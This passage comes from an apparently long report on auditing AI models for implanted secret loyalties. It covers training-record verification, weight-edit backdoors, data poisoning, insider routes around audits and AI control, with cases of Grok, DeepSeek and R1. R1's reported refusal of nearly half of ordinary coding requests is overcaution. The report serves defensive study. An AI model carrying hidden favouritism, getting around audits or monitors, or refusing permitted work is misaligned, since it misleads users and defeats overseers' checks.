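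The developer must not know which segments the auditor will choose, or it could make only those genuine. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) has the developer commit to a Merkle tree of checkpoints before anyone draws the sample. If a share s of the segments is fabricated and the auditor draws k segments, the chance of catching a fabricated one is at least 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. To save storage, the system can draw segments after each pass through the data and delete the rest, but the formula holds only if the draws stay hidden until the developer has committed the whole run.

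Nguyen and colleagues also tried to detect fabricated runs from statistics in the training logs, such as the size and spread of the gradients. None of the statistical detectors they tested could distinguish honest runs from fabricated ones that reused genuine statistics. Normal-looking training curves are therefore weak evidence that the training happened as described.

An auditor can improve on a random sample by adding suspicious segments, such as those with unusual weight changes, those just after the run stopped and restarted, and those that used data from a suspect supplier. Fine-tuning is usually much shorter than pretraining, so the auditor may be able to replay all of it. This would cover the stage at which Lamerton and Roger implanted a loyalty, but only pretraining records could rule out earlier tampering.

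### Making replay exact

If every machine rounded in the same way, the auditor wouldn't need any tolerance. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained models at higher precision than needed, rounded the intermediate results and shared some of the rounding decisions with the auditor. They reproduced training exactly on three types of NVIDIA GPU, for models with up to 117 million parameters.

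A different approach is to make every machine do its arithmetic in the same order. *Verde* (2025) presents RepOps, a software library that does this. Training a small language model with it took up to four times as long on some machines, and each run could use only one GPU.

Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn have since extended RepOps to many GPUs. They used it to train OPEN-1B, a model with 1.61 billion parameters, on 400 billion tokens with 48 H100 chips. They calculated the order of the documents from the random seed and the list of data files, so the order didn't depend on the number of machines. They recorded a hash at each of the 80,957 training steps and published the dataset and a checkpoint for every 100 steps.

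An auditor with one ordinary computer can replay any pretraining step by doing the work of the 48 chips one after another and adding up their results in the same order. The hash of the new weights should match the published one. Even one undisclosed document in that step would almost certainly change the hash.

This exactness made training about five times slower than with standard software on the same machines, and almost seven times slower when the time spent hashing every step is included. The run took 27.8 days of training. At the speed Donaghy and colleagues measured for the standard software, it would have taken about four. They attribute the model's weaker benchmark results partly to this slowdown, because it limited them to a tenth of the data used for a comparable model.

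Replaying the entire run on one machine would take too long, so Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to check individual steps. An altered step could remain hidden until someone has honestly replayed every step. RepOps is also proprietary, so auditors depend partly on Gensyn's software to check Gensyn's model. A replay would also exactly reproduce the effect of any poisoned documents in the declared data, so the auditor would still have to screen that data.

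### Proofs that keep the data secret

Replay usually requires the auditor to have the training data and weights, which developers may refuse to share. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests running the replay on a computer cluster that both sides trust. The auditor receives only hashes of the data and weights, while the cluster runs the checks on the actual files. The cluster can't communicate with the outside world and has no permanent storage, so the developer's secrets don't leave it.

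A zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else, can remove the need for a trusted cluster. For training, the statement is that running a declared procedure on a committed dataset produces a particular set of weights. These proofs use exact whole-number arithmetic, which avoids rounding differences between machines, but the developer has to express every calculation in that form.

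Cryptographic proofs of training are still far too slow for large models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system, Kaizen, needs 882 seconds to prove a single training step for an image classifier with 10.1 million parameters. At that rate, proving as many steps as OPEN-1B's training had would take more than two years, even though the classifier is about 160 times smaller than OPEN-1B. *zkDL* (2023) reports less than a second per step for a different kind of network with 10 million parameters, but each step used only 64 examples.

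Liang and colleagues avoid this burden by having the developer prove how well the finished weights perform on test text. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the text. Liang and colleagues estimate that the proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. They got these figures by adding up timings for the main operations, so the figures don't measure a complete proof.

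Such a proof would stop a developer from switching to a cleaner model after seeing the auditor's tests. Liang and colleagues call it a proof of training, but it doesn't show how the model was trained. An auditor looking for a loyalty would still have to think of the condition that activates it.

The table compares the methods that check the training itself.

| Method | What it shows | Largest model tried | Cost | Effect of hardware differences |
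|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Recorded examples lead from one checkpoint to the next | ResNet-50, about 23 million parameters | Storing checkpoints and repeating the chosen segments | Needs a tolerance |
| Choi and colleagues | The claimed data fits the checkpoints | 1 billion parameters | 1.3% of the training compute, plus any repeated training | Needs a tolerance when repeating training |
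| Nguyen and colleagues | Sampled segments are genuine and the logs look normal | 500,000 parameters | 1.5 to 2.3 times a full retraining, mostly for the auditor's own comparison run | Needs a tolerance |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Repeated training gives identical weights | 117 million parameters | Extra precision and a log of rounding decisions | Removed for three types of GPU |
| Donaghy and colleagues | Any pretraining step gives identical weights | 1.61 billion parameters | Training about five times slower, before hashing | Removed for the supported processors and GPUs |
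| Kaizen | Each step follows the declared procedure, without revealing the data | 10.1 million parameters | 882 seconds per step | Avoided by exact arithmetic |

The largest commercial models are far bigger than any of these. Reward-based training is also harder to verify than pretraining, because the model produces its own training examples during training. Choi and colleagues can't derive a seed from data that doesn't exist yet, and *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* describes reproducing this kind of training as a technical challenge in itself. An auditor could replay the weight updates from logged answers and scores, but would also have to check that the model wrote those answers and the reward model gave those scores.

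### Direct changes to the weights

Someone with access to a checkpoint can edit its weights directly, without training. The developer's records of the data, filters and reward model can therefore be accurate without revealing the change. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, Microsoft researchers have shown that small edits to a model's weights can add a backdoor without retraining, and they recommend comparing models with the original weights.

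If nothing should have changed between the last training checkpoint and the file approved for release, the auditor can simply check that their hashes match. Companies often convert weights to a less precise format before release, which changes the hash, so the auditor may have to repeat the conversion on the checkpoint before comparing.

If the developer did train the model between the two versions, the hashes will differ and the auditor has to compare the weights themselves. Let W₀ be the weights before fine-tuning, W₁ the weights the developer supplied afterwards, and R the weights the auditor gets by replaying the recorded fine-tuning from W₀. The total change is then

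W₁ − W₀ = (R − W₀) + (W₁ − R).

An auditor can replay the recorded training and compare the resulting weights with those of the finished model. If replay is exact, every difference should be zero. If it isn't, the auditor can replay the training several times and check whether the finished model differs from the replays by more than they differ from one another. An edit small enough to fall within that normal variation would still escape detection.

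An auditor who can't replay the training can only look for suspicious patterns in the weight change, W₁ − W₀. ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* reports that fine-tuning tends to change many weights slightly, while the implants Microsoft studied change a few places by a large amount. Microsoft suggests using AI agents to look for such changes. Kevin Kirkwood, of the security company Exabeam, objects that Microsoft has given no detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs for these agents at the scale of a large business. He adds that a method that catches experimental edits may still miss an edit that an attacker designed to evade it.

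These comparisons all depend on a clean W₀. If somebody altered the weights before fine-tuning began, both versions contain the alteration, so it doesn't show up in the difference between them. A company that fine-tunes another developer's model should therefore check its copy against a hash that came directly from that developer. The original developer's training record has to account for everything before that.

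### Checking which model is in use

The auditor also needs to know that users get answers from the approved weights. Banerjee and Aarne recommend regularly hashing the weights on the machines serving the model, ideally through a channel secured by the hardware. Without one, an attacker who controlled the serving software could make it report the approved hash while running a different model. The check should also cover the system prompt and every other model the service might use to answer.

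An outside auditor with a copy of the approved weights can send the same prompts to that copy and to the public service. If the next-word probabilities differ by more than rounding would explain, the company may be running another model or using different settings. This test should expose a crude substitution, but someone hiding a conditional loyalty could serve a model that behaves like the approved one until the activation condition appears. The auditor's prompts would have to trigger that condition by chance, as in a behavioural audit.

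Researchers have also built zero-knowledge proofs that a particular answer came from a committed set of weights. Liang and colleagues cite two such systems for language models, zkLLM and zkGPT. A proof attached to every answer would cover the conversations in which a loyalty might activate, including any that a test with selected prompts missed. If an answer was disloyal, the proof would show that the approved model wrote it, so the auditor could look for the cause in that model's training record.

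## Cases of apparent favouritism in deployed systems

Outsiders have found several commercial AI systems that appear to favour a person, a company or a state. They examined the systems' answers, and sometimes published weights, but did not have the developers' training records.

### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

Elon Musk's company xAI released its chatbot Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. Within two days, users noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's opinion before answering a political question. In *Grok*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes testing this himself after hearing about it from the data scientist Jeremy Howard. He asked Grok which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine and told it to answer in one word. Grok's summary of its reasoning, which users can see, included a search of the social network X for Musk's posts on the subject, after which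 it answered "Israel".

*Grok searches for Elon Musk's opinion before answering tough questions* reports that 54 of the 64 sources Grok cited in Howard's test were about Musk. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports similar searches when Grok was asked about abortion and immigration. But in another user's test, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* describes a deployed model that "systematically" consulted one person's views, but a handful of single runs can't establish that the behaviour was systematic.

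Willison found no mention of Musk in Grok's system prompt, the most obvious possible cause, or in the instructions for its search tool. Grok readily repeated both to him, and the system prompt instructed it to find sources representing all sides. When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok compared both sides' arguments at length despite being asked for a one-word answer. He guessed that Grok looked for Musk's views when asked for its own because it could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner.

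xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) makes it more plausible. In that study, the system prompt told models, truthfully or falsely, which model they were. The researchers then measured how strongly the models associated AI companies and their chief executives with the word "good", and the preferences shifted with the identity in the prompt. An auditor could test xAI's explanation in the same way, by telling Grok that another company built it. If it still looked up Musk's posts, its knowledge of its maker could not be the whole cause.

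xAI's training could also have rewarded agreement with Musk. The Star's *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views* (2025) describes his deliberate efforts to make Grok a challenger to what he considers the technology industry's "woke" orthodoxy. If a reward model gave higher scores to answers that matched his views, Grok could have learned to look them up, and the visible reasoning might have been identical. xAI could settle this with its example conversations, its reward model and the checkpoints from before and after reward-based training. Outsiders have only its explanation and the changes it made to the prompt.

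One new line in Grok's system prompt was an instruction to rely on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of "past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". Another, which Willison (2025) quotes in a later post, was an instruction not to trust outside sources about Grok's identity or preferences. Neither line changes the weights, so whatever caused the searches may remain in the model. An auditor could check by running the same model without the new lines.

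In November 2025, Grok began praising Musk extravagantly. It called him fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and smarter than Albert Einstein, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*. Musk said people had used prompts designed to provoke such answers. As a matched control, some users gave Grok identical prompts about Bill Gates or other figures. VentureBeat's *Grok 4.1 Fast's compelling dev access and Agent Tools API* reports that the answers were often far more critical. This suggests that leading prompts were not the whole explanation.

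These comparisons are weak evidence, however, because people chose which screenshots to share. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants* describes how users in August 2026 got Grok to post false accusations against Musk by asking it to repeat text from their profiles. Anyone who saw only the posts could have concluded that Grok was hostile to him.

### Unauthorised changes to Grok's system prompt

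The Verge reported in February 2025 that Grok had blocked search results saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation (cited in *Corporate Loyalty*, 2026). In May, Grok started bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. In both cases, xAI blamed an "unauthorized" change to the system prompt, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

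xAI gave some details about the second change. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says Unauthorized Modification Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* quotes its statement that the edit happened at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. In Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), the company says that someone had circumvented its code review for prompt changes. It reversed the edit, promised new checks on employees and put Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code.

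If xAI's account is right, an auditor would have found nothing about either incident in the training data. The auditor would have needed the change log, which should contain the old and new text, the account that made the edit and the names of any approvers. xAI gave a precise time for the May edit, which suggests that it had such a log. But *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* notes that the company didn't disclose how the change was made or who made it, so outsiders can't check whether the employee acted alone. Grok described the offending instruction when users asked, but language models can invent such details. The published prompts help with later incidents only if they match the ones in use.

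The May edit promoted a political claim rather than the interests of a named principal. The February change comes closer to implanted favouritism, because it protected two particular people and somebody must have written it. But it was an instruction in the prompt, which the company could delete, and not a disposition trained into the model.

### Chinese state narratives

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the US government's main office for testing commercial AI. In September 2025 it published an evaluation that compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* explains that part of the evaluation used 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations.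 CAISI asked the questions in English and Chinese and measured how often the answers repeated inaccurate or misleading claims of the Chinese Communist Party.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports a smaller gap in English for one model, V3.1, which echoed them in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese answers, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines, so a filter on DeepSeek's website can't explain the difference.

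CAISI has an interest in the result. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directed it to evaluate Chinese models, including for "malign foreign influence", and the Commerce Secretary presented the findings as proof that "American AI dominates". The test also has no matched control for the principal. CAISI counted only Chinese state claims, so the test can't show whether American models repeat misleading claims by the US government. But CAISI has also published results that favour Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* covers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It reports that the model's answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, and with few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had expanded the question set, so these scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

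The difference between languages may be unintended. Chinese text on the web contains more of the Chinese government's view, and a model trained on it may repeat that view in Chinese. A small audit described by StopFake, a site that tracks disinformation, found a similar pattern in Russian. DeepSeek's answers to seven questions about the war in Ukraine were largely accurate in English and Ukrainian, but several of its Russian answers endorsed Kremlin talking points. It seems unlikely that a Chinese company deliberately trained its model to endorse them only in Russian.

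Other evidence suggests that developers do train for political conformity. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) cites data showing that R1-0528, the May 2025 update of DeepSeek's R1 model, was the most tightly controlled version up to then and often gave set phrases from official sources. An update is more likely to change a model's later training than the web text it started from. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that three Chinese chatbots, tested with more than 100 prompts, gave almost the same answers in English, French and Japanese as in Mandarin. That test may have measured the companies' filters as well as their models, which could explain why its results differ from CAISI's for Kimi.

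Individual answers can be evidence for or against favouritism. The Internet Governance Project's *DeepSeek Says Xi Jinping Is a Dictator* (2025) reports that the original R1 called Xi a dictator without the use of any advanced jailbreak.

DeepSeek's records could help establish whether R1's repetition of official claims comes from web text or from later training. According to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, the company says it trained V3-Base, the model underlying R1, on ordinary web pages and e-books without deliberately adding synthetic text. The example conversations, instructions to human raters and reward models from later training would be more useful. Outsiders can investigate part of this themselves because DeepSeek has released V3-Base. If V3-Base already repeats the claims when it completes a text, they probably come from the web. If only the finished model repeats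 them, later training is the more likely source.

Even deliberately trained favouritism of this kind wouldn't necessarily be a secret loyalty. Chinese regulations openly require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", so an informed user would expect some favouritism towards the state. A foreign company that builds a product on the model may not know about the requirement, or how far the favouritism extends.

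### Political terms and insecure code

In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported a less expected effect in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*. CrowdStrike gave the full R1 model 50 programming tasks, with a system prompt that said whom the code was for, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. It ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of this description, for a total of 30,250 requests. The description was irrelevant to the task, so it shouldn't have affected the security of the code.

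Without any such description, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code, compared with 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%. In absolute terms, it is about eight more vulnerable programs per 100.

That comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. Each version of the description produced 250 answers. If the baseline also comes from 250, chance would produce a gap this large about once in 34 comparisons, so three or four of the other 120 versions would show such a gap even if the descriptions had no effect. The broader pattern is more convincing. CrowdStrike says that mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and the banned religious movement Falun Gong all made the code significantly less secure. Its list of descriptions implies that each topic appeared in 12 versions, or 3,000 requests, although the company doesn't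 publish its statistical tests.

Another language model judged whether the code was vulnerable, with 91% accuracy on 85 answers that a person had also scored. It may have been less accurate when a program mentioned the Uyghurs, because the mention could have made it more likely to label the code vulnerable. CrowdStrike could check this by removing such names from the code before scoring it.

The refusals are harder to dismiss. R1 declined 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. In some of those cases, R1 planned the whole program in its reasoning and then gave a one-line refusal. CrowdStrike ran the raw weights, so the refusals came from the model itself.

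CrowdStrike says it can't determine the cause, but it thinks DeepSeek probably didn't train R1 to write insecure code for these groups. Its preferred explanation is a form of emergent misalignment, in which political training taught the model to associate the names with something bad, and this then affected unrelated work. One of the tested descriptions mentions the Islamic State. If R1's code for that group was just as insecure, the effect may have more to do with disreputable names in general than with Beijing's interests. DeepSeek's training data would be better evidence. Examples that paired flawed code with these groups would suggest sabotage, while political answers and refusals alone would fit CrowdStrike's explanation.

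CrowdStrike sells security products and ends its report with an advertisement for one, so it gains from alarming results. However, it publishes its list of descriptions and warns that R1 won't always write insecure code when these terms appear.

### Later tests

Researchers have since looked for favouritism towards the companies that make the models. *Corporate Loyalty* reports that some systems play down their own creators' controversies more than other companies'. *Value Leakage* (2026) showed models a post about artificial general intelligence (AGI), varied the company tagged in it, and asked them to estimate the probability that language models would lead to AGI by 2035. Claude Opus 4.7's estimate was about 3.2% higher when the post tagged its maker, Anthropic. GPT-5.5's estimate didn't change for OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was about 3.9% lower for Google.

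Measuring differences this small took thousands of answers per model, and no user would notice them in a conversation. The differences also point in different directions, which is hard to reconcile with a general tendency of models to favour their makers. The name swap can't show whether anyone intended the differences.

CAISI's later work adds less. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from May 2026, covers capabilities and cost but not state narratives.

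### Why these cases can't show how common secret loyalties are

As of October 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed a deliberately implanted secret loyalty in a deployed frontier model. Even *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, which argues that the danger is urgent, relies on evidence from experimental models and the Grok 4 searches.

Outsiders found the known cases because the behaviour was visible or because they had guessed its subject. Grok's searches appeared on the screen. If xAI had hidden them, Willison would have seen only Grok's answer, "Israel". CAISI and CrowdStrike already suspected that a Chinese model might favour the Chinese state, so they could write questions about Taiwan and Tibet. All these tests would probably have missed a loyalty to an obscure supplier that was active only in conversations about procurement.

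A list of known cases overrepresents favouritism that is easy to find. Suppose that 20 deployed models had a well-hidden loyalty and that an audit had a 5% chance of exposing each one. Auditors would still have a 36% chance of finding none of them. If the chance of exposing each one were 50%, the chance of finding none would be about one in a million. The absence of confirmed cases is reassuring only if audits are good at finding such loyalties. Lamerton and Roger's static techniques found nothing until the auditor knew the principal.

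Suspicion also determines which models people test and for what. The US government asked CAISI to examine Chinese models, so CAISI's results can't show that Chinese models favour their government more than American models favour theirs. To estimate how common secret loyalties are, auditors would have to choose models without regard to suspicion, test them all for loyalty to the same range of principals, and use methods with a known success rate on comparable model organisms.

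## What process evidence would convince an outside auditor

Most people who rely on an AI model will never see its training record. They depend on an auditor, who depends in turn on what the developer hands over. Before an auditor can reasonably conclude that nobody implanted favouritism, the evidence has to meet five requirements:

1. It covers everything that shaped the model's behaviour.
2. Nobody has altered it.
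3. It belongs to the weights that users get.
4. It would probably look different if somebody had implanted favouritism.
5. Someone outside the suspected principal's control has checked it.

### A complete, unaltered record of the right model

The record needs to be complete because an attacker can use whatever it leaves out. Suppose a developer can account for 99.9% of a corpus of 10 million documents. The remaining 10,000 are forty times the 250 that were enough to plant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The record also needs to cover every stage of training, because a perfect record of pretraining won't show that an employee added the loyalty through the example conversations or the human ratings.

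The person with the most reason to alter the training record may also have access to it. Hashes protect the record only if someone outside the company receives them before training. If the developer computes them on the day the auditor arrives, an employee could already have removed the poisoned examples.

The training record must also match the system in use. Even a flawless record of Grok's training would not have shown the May 2025 edit to its system prompt. The record also goes out of date whenever the company updates the model, so an audit of October's weights doesn't cover November's unless the auditor checks the training in between. Methods of proving that a record matches a model, such as exactly replaying parts of the training, have so far worked only on models much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

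### How much a clean result proves

The value of process evidence depends on how much it adds to the audit's power, which is the chance that the audit finds implanted favouritism if there is any. A signed policy that forbids tampering with training data can be complete and authentic but still worthless as evidence, because it would look the same whether or not anyone tampered.

Bayes' rule shows how power affects the conclusion. Let π be the probability of implanted favouritism before the audit, w the audit's power and a its false-alarm rate. After a clean result, the probability is

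π(1 − w) / [π(1 − w) + (1 − π)(1 − a)].

Suppose 1% of models have implanted favouritism and the audit never raises a false alarm. Out of 100,000 models, 1,000 have it. An audit with 10% power catches 100 of them and passes the other 900, along with 99,000 clean models. The probability that a model which passes has implanted favouritism is therefore 0.9%, barely below the original 1%. An audit with 90% power passes only 100 of the 1,000, which lowers the probability to 0.1%.

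The 1% is an assumption, since nobody knows the true figure. If the auditor starts with a 10% suspicion, they should still have a 1.1% suspicion after a clean audit with 90% power.

False alarms matter because an audit provides no information if it flags clean and poisoned data equally often. Draganov and colleagues came close to this with their hard-to-spot poison. None of their four main filters flagged more than 6% of the poisoned examples, and the filters flagged clean examples at comparable rates. Passing those filters would barely change the likelihood that a dataset contains this kind of poison.

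An auditor can estimate an audit's power, meaning its chance of detecting a planted loyalty, by having a red team plant known loyalties and counting how many the audit finds. If it finds all ten out of ten, the 95% lower limit on its power is 74%. To support a claim of 90% power at the same confidence level, it would have to find 29 out of 29. The estimate applies only to attacks like the ones the red team tried.

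*ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, Tom Davidson's research note of January 2026, proposes testing defences against progressively harder attacks. The defenders first fix their methods. The red team may then insert large amounts of poisoned data at any point in training. If that fails, it may practise against the defenders' methods, and after that inspect the model's weights midway through training. Whenever the red team wins, the defenders improve their methods and the contest starts again. An audit might have a 90% chance of catching an outsider who posts text on the web, but a 10% chance of catching an employee who has studied the filters.

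### When two clean audits are not independent

Suppose one auditor examines the training record and another tests the finished model, each with 90% power, so each misses 10% of the models with implanted favouritism. Multiplying the two miss rates gives 1%, so two clean results would reduce the probability of implanted favouritism from the original 1% to about 0.01%.

Multiplying the two audits' miss rates assumes that the audits fail independently, so that a loyalty that gets past one auditor is no more likely than any other to get past the second. This may be false even if everyone is honest. If both auditors use the same list of suspected principals, they will both tend to miss a loyalty to someone who isn't on it. If they use the same language model to judge documents and answers, they will share its blind spots.

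An insider who controls both audits breaks the assumption completely. An executive could give one auditor a clean dataset and the other a clean copy of the model, and both would honestly report that they had found nothing. Suppose that one in five of the people who implant favouritism can do this, while the audits work as before against everyone else. The chance that both miss is then

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.208.

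Two clean results now leave about a 0.21% probability of implanted favouritism, twice as high as after a clean result from a single audit with 90% power that nobody could subvert. Making both audits perfect at catching everyone except the insider would lower the figure only to 0.20%. Any substantial further reduction has to come from taking the evidence out of the insider's control.

### Whom the auditor depends on

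Banerjee and Aarne point to Theranos, Enron and the Volkswagen emissions fraud as examples of what can happen when a few people hold power without accountability. An auditor who suspects a company's chief executive shouldn't accept a dataset chosen by the executive's staff, or let the executive decide who does the audit and what they publish.

An auditor's independence depends on the suspected principal. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, doesn't answer to Beijing, so it is well placed to look for loyalty to the Chinese state, but it would be a poor choice to investigate loyalty to an American president. No single auditor is independent of every plausible principal, which is a reason to use several.

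A developer can influence an audit in many ways, including through financial ties to the auditor. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside researchers working inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. But the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators has published an open letter against such commercial ties.

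The research nonprofit Transluce is financially more independent. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that the nonprofit accepts no payment from OpenAI for its six-week pilot, although OpenAI covers computing costs. But OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that the team from Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, may speak only to employees OpenAI has selected. If one of OpenAI's managers were the suspect, that rule could prevent the auditor from interviewing the most useful witness.

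Companies and evaluators have also argued about publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

The eventual terms are looser than that. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo has to accept some redactions, but OpenAI may not demand them merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something, so they can see there is a gap, though they can't judge how serious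 it is.

Transluce can bypass the executives by taking disputes directly to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive Transluce's unredacted findings. This is a safeguard against an executive suspected of being the principal, provided that he has no influence over the committee.

### Which combination of defences to use

Davidson describes three plans, which differ in how well the company protects its models and data:

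| Measure | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits of the trained model, including its internals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reliable protection against someone swapping the deployed model or its prompt | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tamper-proof tracking of all training data | Yes | No | No |

In January 2026 Davidson suspected that the leading companies were following Plan C. The easiest attack under that plan requires no poisoned data, because the attacker can fine-tune a separate copy of the model to be loyal and swap it for the approved one after the audits. He calls this purely a security problem, since better auditing doesn't help if the auditors examined a different model.

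Plan B closes that route but lets an attacker add training data that nobody records. The attacker can then make the loyalty depend on any password, and the defenders can look for it only in the finished model. Davidson expects this to be inadequate eventually and would use Plan B only while a company is building the systems for Plan A.

Under Plan A, the attacker's data has to be recorded. The company can filter it before training, and if the filter fails, the record can still guide a later audit. Being able to do that audit is the best argument for tracking everything, because a company can't record data retroactively. Davidson also warns that the tracking infrastructure may take a long time to build, so companies might have to start well before the danger arrives.

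Still, Davidson writes that black-box audits could "probably" catch a secret loyalty today, though this could change as models become better at hiding secrets. He makes the remark as a brief example in what he calls a rough research note, and he cites no experiment for it. It seems to conflict with the results of Lamerton and Roger, whose black-box techniques missed a loyalty until the auditor knew the principal. Davidson may have a different kind of loyalty in mind. He worries most about models that pursue someone's interests all the time, and current models might be bad at concealing that. Lamerton and Roger's small models had a much narrower loyalty, which stayed inactive in most conversations.

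There is also a reasonable case for relying on Plan B for a while. Without a data record, defenders might still win if they have far more computing power than the attacker or can retrain the model after the attacker finishes. They might also prevent harm from a loyalty they fail to detect. Davidson suggests researching all three possibilities, and would put about 55% of additional research effort into Plan B, 40% into Plan A and 5% into Plan C. He favours Plan B because companies are likely to be using it if superhuman AI arrives within a few years, and because he expects more capable AI to help build Plan A's tracking systems later.

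Draganov and colleagues found that no data screening reliably stopped their attack, so they want companies to add white-box methods and audits of the trained model.

Their own audits only partly support this. They asked a model poisoned to like Ronald Reagan simple questions, such as what its favourite thing was, and had another model judge the answers. The judge flagged a problem in every evaluation of the poisoned model, but also in 30% of evaluations of a clean one. If an auditor initially put the chance of poisoning at 1%, one such flag would raise it to only about 3%. When they made the favouritism conditional, so that mentioning Reagan made the model favour Catholicism, direct questions and prefilling both worked much less well. The automated auditor Petri barely distinguished poisoned models from clean ones, whether or not the favouritism was conditional.

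Banerjee and Aarne accept that every defence may fail and recommend four layers. In the first three, the company secures the systems on which it trains and runs the model, audits the data, and audits the model at every checkpoint. The fourth is AI control, in which the operator treats even a model that has passed its audits as possibly disloyal. The operator monitors the model's actions and written reasoning, gives it narrow tasks, and isolates it from systems it could damage.

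Control has the great advantage that it doesn't require anyone to have found the loyalty. It should work better against a coding assistant that tries to copy secret files than against an adviser that is slightly too generous to one politician, because no single answer from the adviser would give the operator a reason to block it. The four layers also share people and systems. An administrator who can edit the training logs may also be able to switch off the monitor, in which case the layers would provide much less protection than four independent ones.

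Together, these arguments favour Plan A with Banerjee and Aarne's control measures added. Data records and model tests compensate for each other's most obvious weaknesses, but neither is enough if the auditor can't establish which model is in use.

### Objections to opening the training process

Developers treat their data and training methods as trade secrets. Reuters reports that companies fear embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to competitors. To prevent this, they have discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. But an auditor may need the information a company most wants to protect. A list of data suppliers, for example, is commercially valuable and also shows who could have supplied poisoned examples.

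Auditing the training process also carries a security risk, because every auditor who learns how a developer's data filters work is another person a foreign intelligence service could recruit to help get poisoned text past the filters. A developer could reduce this risk by letting auditors test the filters with planted documents without reading the code, but the auditors would then need another way to check that the developer used the same filters in training.

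Privacy is a problem when a developer trains on its users' conversations. People who told a chatbot about an illness didn't agree to let an auditor read about it. However, an auditor who can't see any user data can't check whether a coordinated group of users has been rewarding slanted answers. One compromise would be to run the auditor's searches on the developer's machines and release only totals, such as how often users approved answers that praised each politician. The auditor would still need assurance that the developer had run the searches on all the data.

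The strongest objection may be that collecting this evidence slows development. Banerjee and Aarne admit that many of their measures slow developers down enough to discourage companies from adopting them. Exact replay causes even more delay, since it made the training of OPEN-1B about five times slower.

Storage is less of an obstacle to tracking data than to keeping a full history of the weights. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a model with 5 trillion parameters trained on 100 trillion tokens. At about four bytes per token, the text would take up 400 terabytes, while saving the weights at each of 100,000 steps would take up a million. Davidson's Plan A requires the text and its history, not every version of the weights. Images, video and transcripts from reward-based training would add to the total, but a company that can afford to train such a model can probably afford to store its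 training data.

### What outsiders can see now

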